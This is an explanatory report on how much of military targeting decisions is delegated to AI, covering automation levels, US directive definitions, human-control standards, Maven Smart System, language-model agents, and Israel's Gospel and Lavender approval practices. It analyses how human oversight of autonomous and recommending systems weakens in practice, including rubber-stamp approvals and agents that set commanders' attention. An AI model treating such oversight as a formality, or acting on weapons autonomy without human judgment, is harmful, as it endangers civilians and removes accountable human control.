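# Delegating Security Decisions to AI: Advisory, Approval-Based and Autonomous Stages

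## What it means to delegate a security decision, and the three stages

Delegating a security decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system do part of the work of deciding whether an army, police force or other arm of the state should use force, detain someone, shut down a network or turn a traveller away. The systems range from software that sorts drone footage for an analyst to missile batteries that fire at incoming rockets without a human order. They differ in how much of the decision the machine performs and what is left to the person accountable for it.

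Take one decision: whether to strike a vehicle. A truck is moving along a road behind the front, and a drone is filming it.

At the advisory stage, software sorts, detects or predicts something, and a person forms the proposal. The software picks the truck out of the footage, labels it a probable rocket launcher and perhaps predicts where it is heading. An analyst compares the label with other reports and works out whether the truck is worth attacking. A commander then decides whether to attack it.

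At the approval-based stage, the software proposes a specific strike, such as attacking a particular truck at a given place, with a given munition, within the next ten minutes. A nomination is a specific person, object or place that a system or an analyst proposes for attack, and the approver is the person who must authorise the attack before it can happen. The approver starts from a finished case instead of building one, which is a different job from the analyst's, even if the same officer does both.

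At the autonomous stage, the commander makes an earlier, more general decision. She sends a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with permission to attack up to two rocket launchers. The area, period, target type and number of attacks are the engagement limits. The munition finds the truck and dives at it. This is supervised autonomy if someone is watching and can call off the attack. Otherwise, the commander makes her last decision affecting the truck when she sends the munition, before she knows the truck exists.

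### The targeting cycle

The strike on the truck is one step in a longer process called the targeting cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published military doctrines into four phases. First, commanders set goals, such as stopping rocket fire on a town. Second, their staff identify and list targets whose loss would serve those goals, and choose the means of attack. Third, forces find the particular target, identify it and attack it. Fourth, the staff assess whether the attack worked, and their findings shape the next round. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes run at the same time, so a decision to attack can begin in any of the first three.

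An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, works only in the third phase. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system, which gives people information, rankings or recommendations but does not carry out the action, can work across several phases. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore lead straight to an attack, while one by a support system does harm only if somebody acts on it.

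The second route includes a person, and the case for human approval depends on that person stopping some of the errors. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends. Where that happens, the two technologies differ much less in their effects than their descriptions suggest.

"Decision support" also covers a wide range of software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, because the two raise different problems. The first belongs to the advisory stage and the second to the approval-based stage, though officials often discuss them as a single category.

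### Ten levels, and then four functions

Engineers worked on this question long before it reached weapons policy. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never meant the levels as a guide to design. Later writers usually condense the original table to something like the version below. The right-hand column adds a rough match with the three stages.

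| Level | What the computer does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | No delegation |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Approval-based |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves | Approval-based |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Autonomous, supervised |
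| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Autonomous |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Autonomous |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything without regard to the person | Autonomous |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for security decisions because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. Officials can accurately describe both levels as human oversight, but if the officer overseeing a strike is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the strike does not happen at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

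The scale has a serious gap, though, because it mostly rates how a system chooses and carries out actions. Software might steer the cameras, label every vehicle in a province and hide the ones it scores as harmless, but never suggest what to do about any of them. It would rank at or near the bottom of the ten levels, even though the officer using it would see only the vehicles it hadn't hidden.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) deal with this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The province-wide labelling software has a high level of automation in the first two functions and a low level in the last two, so it is autonomous in analysis and advisory in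 action. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a truck she has found and identified herself has the opposite profile. She gathers the information, analyses it and chooses the action, and the missile flies the last few kilometres alone.

Delegation cannot be ranked on a single scale. Such a scale would rank the missile as more delegated than the labelling software, because the machine carries out the strike. But the pilot has seen her target, while the officer using the software may be relying on a machine's description of the situation. The name of a stage describes only who forms and who authorises the action, and at the advisory stage it is usually more important to know how much of the analysis the machine did.

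Shneiderman (2020) went further and treated automation and human control as two independent dimensions, so a designer can aim for a high degree of both. This usefully corrects the assumption that more automation always reduces human control. The argument is less convincing when the system and the human would have to act in the same few seconds, as when a missile is incoming.

### In, on and out of the loop

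Public debate mostly uses fewer terms. Wood (2026), a philosopher of military ethics, gives their usual meanings. A human is in the loop when they have a direct role in the system's decision-making. A human is on the loop when the system carries out engagements without human input but the human can override it throughout. A human is off the loop (others say "out of the loop") when nobody can guide or override the system after deployment.

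In-the-loop systems correspond to the approval-based stage, on-the-loop systems to supervised autonomy, and off-the-loop systems to the rest of the autonomous stage. The vocabulary has no separate term for the advisory stage, so "in the loop" covers both an analyst who spends a day assembling the case against the truck and an approver who spends a few seconds on a case that software assembled. The terms also describe a person's role in the process but not what the person is able to do in it. Wood observes that operators may have to press a button before each weapon release and still lack the understanding of the machine and the situation that real control would need.

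### How the Pentagon draws the lines

Much of the debate takes its official definitions from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The directive is due for another revision. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order in June 2026, and the accompanying memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

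An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subclass designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, defines an operator as a person.

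Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, except for certain mainly defensive uses. The boundary between the two categories is unclear in several places, which matters because it affects whether a weapon needs this approval.

One unclear term is "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case between the two. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. An operator selected the formation, but the drones would now be judging which tanks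 belonged to it, which closely resembles selecting targets.

Another difficulty is that one weapon can fit both definitions, since a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to attack only what an operator selected. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Here a setting and a procedure separate the approval-based stage from the autonomous stage, and a commander under pressure can change either much faster than engineers can rebuild a drone. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had at least one safeguard, requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its radio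 link would not pick new targets.

The directive's largest gap is its scope. It covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so software that nominates a thousand trucks as targets falls outside it, while the missile that an approver then fires at one of them counts as semi-autonomous. For the same reason, nobody can say with confidence where the directive would place what the company Scale AI has called "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and execute multi-step actions.

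### Competing standards for the human role

Definitions classify the machines, while a second set of phrases describes what the human must contribute. Governments and campaigners have argued over the wording of those phrases for more than a decade.

The term "meaningful human control" came from Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36, who in 2013 urged the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted humans to have this control over *individual attacks*, which on a strict reading would require a person to attend to each one. Wood objects that Moyes and his group did not explain what the control would consist of. He also argues that some later versions amount to an unstated ban on fully autonomous systems, since they require a human to be present at the moment when such a system, by definition, has none.

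Wood argues instead that a person can control a system by setting limits beforehand. In his example, he sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. It then heats or cools the room without him, but the temperature is still his doing. One objection is that a thermostat cannot take account of moral reasons that might bear on the case, such as a visit from a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous. Wood accepts the example but concludes that the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he was the one who failed to think of the colleague.

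This seems right to me as an account of blame, or at least hard to escape. The commander who sent the munition over that ten-kilometre square is responsible for what it attacks. It is weaker as an account of protection, because holding someone responsible for the chilled colleague does not prevent the chilling. Limits set beforehand prevent wrong attacks only so far as the commander could foresee what would enter the area. It is fair to assume that foresight over open sea, but not on a road that civilians use.

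The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It refers to judgment rather than control and does not tie that judgment to each attack, so a decision made before launch may satisfy it. The Department of Defense also requires that trained operators be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or obtain further operator input. The department has never specified what level of judgment is appropriate, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticised both versions of the directive for this. Just Security says the vagueness is deliberate, citing a 2016 US statement that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

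Negotiators under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on these weapons, have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood attributes the change mostly to some states feeling that "meaningful human control" had become too political. The new phrase includes both "judgment" and "control" and lets the amount required depend on the circumstances. This makes it easier for diplomats to agree on, but it also makes it harder to say what a state would have to do to breach it.

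### A test in six conditions

An army can claim to meet any of these three standards without demonstrating anything specific. Six conditions seem necessary for a person's approval to change which attacks happen.

1. The approver has information that does not come from the machine.
2. The approver has enough time to use it.
3. The approver is competent, which includes knowing how this system tends to go wrong.
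4. The approver has the authority to refuse.
5. Refusals occur in practice.
6. A record exists that makes someone answerable for the decision.

The list was compiled for this report from the literature on automation and on weapons. No treaty or directive contains it in this form, and a reader could reasonably merge two of the conditions or add a seventh.

The first condition guards against automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An approver who checks the label "rocket launcher" by looking at the same image the machine used may make the same mistake. A radio intercept or a call to a unit near the road would provide an independent check.

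Older research on automation is most useful on the questions of time and competence. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then expect the same operator to take over in abnormal conditions, using skills that get little practice in normal ones. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes similar problems with weapons, where operators may be unable to match machine speeds or may watch for so long that their attention drifts, and where an interface that hides uncertainty makes their power to intervene largely symbolic.

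Authority to refuse and actual refusals are separate conditions, because an approver may hold a formal veto for years and never use it. An unused veto proves little by itself, since the nominations might all have been sound, so refusals have to be compared with the system's error rate. Suppose software nominates 1,000 vehicles and 100 of them are wrong. An approver who refuses none lets all 100 errors through. One who refuses 100 at random stops about 10 of the errors and discards about 90 correct nominations. Refusals have to fall on the mistakes, and some will not, because people also show algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine.

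The record matters because so many people shape the result. The essay on embedded judgment spreads human control over designers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators in some ways have the least. That is a fair objection to any test that considers only the operator. The six conditions therefore apply to anyone whose judgment an army offers as the human contribution. For the munition over the ten-kilometre square, that is first of all the commander who drew the square. Applying the conditions to her means asking what she knew about the traffic on that road, apart from what the software reported, and whether she could have said no.

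## How AI systems recommend targets to commanders

An American commander deciding whether to strike the truck would probably see it first on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, built by Palantir. Maven combines reports from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and proposes weapons for attacking them. It is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons itself. An officer who uses only the map is working at the advisory stage. She moves to the approval-based stage if she accepts a weapon that Maven proposes for a target, which she can do on the same screen.

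### From drone footage to a targeting platform

US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to search the footage with software, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven's algorithms reached the battlefield in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

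The platform took shape in the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps developed it through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding, identifying, prioritising and attacking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets, while developers worked in 90-day cycles. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and the resulting software became a tool for selecting actions as well as analysing information. An analyst could send a highlighted image to the officer choosing targets, who could pass it to a firing unit, and it then returned to an analyst who assessed the damage.

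### What drops out between the sensor and the screen

The most detailed public description of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper relies partly on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, which are better evidence of what the software is meant to do than of how well it does it.

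US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Some information is missing before any algorithm runs, because a sensor records only what it can detect where it is pointed. For example, drone video of a courtyard doesn't show a family inside the house.

Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each object that resembles a type of target in their training data. The models normally score every detection, and someone has to choose the score above which a box appears. Suppose 10,000 vehicles are moving through a province and 100 of them are rocket launchers. With a lenient setting, the model boxes 90 launchers but also 3 percent of the other vehicles. Fewer than a quarter of the resulting 387 boxes are correct. With a strict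 setting, it boxes 60 launchers and 20 other vehicles. The officer's list is then three-quarters correct and looks much more trustworthy, but her screen doesn't show that 40 launchers are missing.

Footage that the AI system hasn't marked with boxes still exists, but hardly anyone will watch it because there is so much of it. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

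A correct detection can also mislead. In 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's correct detection made the vehicle a possible target but gave no information about the people inside.

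The next step, fusion, combines the sources on one map. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Cukor has estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Fusion saves time, but combining several reports into one symbol can hide how old they are and whether they disagree. In February 2026, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people. Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press accounts summarised by Newser. The reported error was in a stored record, not in object detection, but a fused map also reproduces errors from the databases it draws on.

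Software can also rank candidate targets. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ordered them by importance. If staff have time to examine only forty, the targets ranked lower are effectively excluded. The ranking also depends on what its designers counted as important. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning.

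Once a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and compares them on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes both the weapon platform and the munition. CSIS notes that the interface also shows civilian populations. But the options listed are all ways to attack, so the officer would have to think of alternatives such as waiting an hour or sending a patrol to look.

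The display outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. A building without a blue outline may be a lawful target or a clinic that nobody entered on the no-strike list, and the two look the same on the screen.

These omissions can accumulate from one round of the targeting cycle to the next. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. A site that the software missed in the morning has no damage report, so it is less likely to appear on the afternoon's list. Someone reviewing that list can reject a bad entry, but would have to check other sources to notice a missing one. When people fail to act because a machine gave no alert, psychologists call it an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

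### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's value is a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps showed that its targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. She gives no data or reference for this. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023, but she was studying how the military developed the software rather than how well it performed. She is also comparing exercises with a war, and she doesn't define performance, which might mean the number of targets, the speed of handling them or the share that were correct.

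The claim changed as others repeated it. CSIS quotes it faithfully but calls it an assessment of the system's impact, which makes it sound more like a measurement than it was. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the statement that units such as the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Her comparison was of staff numbers, not time or accuracy, and the factor may come from dividing 2,000 staff by 20.

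The figure of 1,000 an hour has been used for both decisions and recommendations. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped units would one day make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven's image analysis, said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If 20 people divided those recommendations equally and each judged their share alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

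Accuracy figures are scarcer. In tests before the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the corps, and it did worse outside the desert terrain that dominated its training data. Developers have had time to improve it since. Even current figures of this kind wouldn't show whether Maven helps analysts, because that would require comparing the same analysts with and without it.

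The numbers were much larger in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles the attacker has. These figures show that Maven did not prevent a very fast campaign and probably helped it, but not how many of the 13,000 were the right targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

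Independent evidence about harm comes mainly from an earlier conflict, in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased there after the US military introduced Maven, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes targeting less harmful to civilians, but it can't establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can separate them from the rest of the campaign.

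### What language models add

Maven also gives its users access to large language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. During the Iran campaign the model was Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since put that arrangement in doubt. Defense One (2026) reported that Claude is one component of the larger platform, correcting early press accounts that sometimes described it as if it ran the targeting.

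The models let an officer ask questions in ordinary language instead of searching databases. They summarise uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. In Manson's book, an unnamed official says the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both numbers without explaining how they were measured.

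A model's summary is harder to check than a yellow box on an image. An analyst who doubts the box can look at the picture underneath, but checking a summary of forty reports means opening the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now tend to look plausible, so an analyst may not be able to spot them from the text alone. A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose one report describes an unconfirmed sighting, by a single source, of a truck "resembling" a launcher. A summary that mentions "a reported launcher" leaves out the doubt and the fact that there was only one source. Drafted options have a related weakness. If all three depend on the truck being a launcher, choosing among them does not test whether it is one.

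Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) summarises a more fundamental objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some problems need more steps than that allows, but the model will still produce an answer. Finding the best way to assign 50 aircraft to 300 targets could be one of them. The argument is weaker against a system that passes the calculation to ordinary software, as a sensible designer would make it do. The argument is a good reason to control which tasks staff give to the model, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model will misread an intelligence report, and neither CSIS nor Defense One gives an error rate for that.

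### Agents that start the process

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised that the agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The officials said the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

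Descriptions of the agent network vary. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says it covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to destroying it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials want to begin with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with humans in supervisory roles. Supervision would be a looser form of control than approving each decision.

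In the public demonstrations of Maven, an officer selects a detection and then looks for ways to strike it. Agents that scan continuously can begin this process themselves, so software determines when a commander's attention is needed and for what. The commander still chooses, but the announcement sets no minimum time for her to do so.

Suppliers also want agents to direct the sensors. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a paper for Scale AI, proposes agents that respond to a faint anomaly from one sensor by sending a better sensor to investigate. This would be a sensible use of scarce sensors and could expose false alarms. But detailed evidence would accumulate around whatever the software flagged first, while the places it passed over would stay poorly observed. A commander who later compared the files on a flagged place and an unflagged one could easily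 mistake the difference in the amount of evidence for a difference in the targets.

A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon teams were eager to build their own agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### Ukraine, NATO, Russia and China

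Ukraine's systems grew out of a different problem, coordinating many small units under fire. Delta is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports of enemy positions. Kropyva is a tablet application that artillery crews use to plot targets and calculate how to aim. Kahn and colleagues group both with GisArta as decision-support systems that combine sensor data and offer algorithmic recommendations, but Delta and Kropyva do different work. Unlike Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which nominate targets, Delta mostly helps people see what is there, and Kropyva is most useful after someone has chosen a target. A mistake in Delta can therefore put the wrong object on everyone's map, while a mistake in Kropyva is more likely to send a shell to the wrong place.

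Some NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. Probasco notes that the software can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role and security clearance. Allies need these controls to share a system, but with them an American officer and a European one may see different evidence for the same target nomination.

Much less is documented about Russia and China. Kahn and colleagues report that both are experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but little can be inferred from this about what their commanders see.

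### Choosing from a set the machine made

Of the six conditions for approval, authority to refuse is the easiest to meet on paper. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the unpublished text leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. But a commander can refuse only what reaches her, so her veto has no effect when a launcher was never flagged or an option was never drafted.

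With Maven, the hardest requirement to meet is the one for information that does not come from the machine. The old disconnected systems were slow, but an analyst might get a second opinion from another terminal. The doctrine's drafters expect AI to corroborate target data by comparing several platforms. This works when the platforms make different errors, but adds little when the same model has labelled the images being compared. Some targeting experts suggest a more promising check, in which software compares a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. A public map can also be wrong, but it usually won't repeat an error in a military database.

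Users need experience with the software's failures to use it competently. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they could ask its developers to improve it. Few later users have had such access to developers. A senior official told Harper's conference audience in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Roughly half had therefore used it for less than nine months, most of that during a war.

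Stanley announced how many targets US forces struck but not how many recommendations their staff rejected. Even a rejection rate would not count the candidates the software left out, because staff can only reject what it recommends. To measure those omissions, analysts would have to search a random sample of the footage without boxes and count what the software had missed.

A last difficulty is that the US may not be recording whether it used AI in individual strikes, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. One of the few public links between AI and specific strikes came when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes in Iraq. The Defense Department later admitted that those strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Knowing that Maven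 was involved isn't enough to tell whether it flagged the place where he died, ranked it highly or only displayed what an analyst had already found. To find out, an investigator would need a record of what the software displayed and what it left out.

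## How recommended targets are approved for attack

If an officer accepts Maven's proposal and nominates the truck, several other people normally examine the nomination before anyone fires. In the American system, they have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who match weapons to targets), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Other armies organise the work differently but ask much the same questions.

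Analysts first have to confirm that the truck is a rocket launcher and that it belongs to the enemy. They can stop the nomination by withholding confirmation. Because they are closest to the raw evidence, they have the best chance of noticing that the truck is actually carrying drainpipes. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald also carried, reported that before the Gaza war, Israeli analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current.

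Targeteers then make a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts how many civilians the attack would harm. The estimate depends on the munition, the time of day and who is nearby. If it is high, the staff may choose a smaller munition, wait until the truck has left the village or send the decision to a more senior commander. If the targeteers have undercounted the people nearby, the estimate will be too low even if they do the rest carefully.

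A military lawyer considers whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test called proportionality. In the American system, the lawyer advises and the commander decides. Israel was stricter about its target bank, a stored list of approved targets, and required both a senior officer and a military lawyer to validate each entry. In either system, the lawyer works mostly from facts that other people supply.

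The authorising commander has the clearest power to refuse a nominated target, but she usually receives only a short summary of the evidence and may not know which parts of it came from software.

The crew makes the final check. A drone operator who sees children beside a targeted truck can still call off the attack, and the law of war requires the operator to do so if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would clearly be excessive. A crew firing a cruise missile at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the target, so it can check whether the coordinates match the order but not whether the order is right.

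People with more authority to refuse a target therefore tend to have less contact with the evidence. The time available also varies. The truck may have to pass every stage within ten minutes, while a building on a prepared list can pass most of them months before the attack. For the building, the commander depends on somebody having noticed any change since then.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the best-known case of people approving large numbers of machine-recommended targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Gospel as a tool that generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to determine when a target is at a particular location. The Conversation relays a report that the tool alerted the military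 when people Lavender had identified returned home, often to their families.

Gospel combines the output of hundreds of predictive algorithms. They search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and Gospel gives the coordinates. Engineers trained one algorithm to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

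Lavender, which dates from 2020, scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the Post, the score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. The first two signs are weak on their own, because a militant's cousin might be in the same family chat group and war makes many people change address.

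The tools removed a limit on how many targets the military could produce. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, which generated 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day since the war began.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it made errors in about 10 percent of cases. Fortune (2024) repeated the figures but could not verify them because the sources were unnamed. If that error rate applied to everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the number of them whom Israel attacked could be much lower. Even a correct mark only identifies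 a suspected militant, and someone still has to decide whether attacking that person, in that place and with those neighbours, is lawful.

### Did approvals take 20 seconds?

One of +972's sources said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" when approving Lavender's targets (Longreads, 2024). The source normally spent about "20 seconds" checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had selected someone or to examine the underlying intelligence.

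The IDF rejected this account in a statement quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described its software as information management tools for analysts. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. The Conversation quotes an officer who called reviewing every target "not feasible at all".

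Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two sides' accounts and finds them partly compatible, because software could gather the data in both. The important question is whether an analyst then examined the result before it reached the people who carried out the strike. Three people later told the Post that Lavender scored individuals on their likelihood of being militants, which is harder to reconcile with the denial.

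The Post also reported a much wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours for a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". Before the war, staff needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male.

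Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote, where they call the claim that approval took only seconds "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. The Post's reporting supports this argument better than it supports their doubt about the timing. It contradicts the idea that every approver had only seconds, but staff who had to check only a target's sex could easily have finished in 20 seconds.

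None of the sources could know everything about how long approvals took. +972's source knew first-hand how long one officer spent, but probably not how long hundreds of colleagues did. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and could compare practices, but the average can't be worked out from a range of three minutes to five hours. The IDF are best placed to measure the time, if their software logs when an officer opens and approves a file, but they also have the strongest interest in the result. Their statements describe the rules, which soldiers may not have followed. Kahn and colleagues gathered no evidence of their own about Gaza and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

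Review probably varied widely between units and from week to week, and was sometimes almost absent early in the war. How often it was absent is unknown, but would matter more than whether the shortest check took 20 seconds or three minutes.

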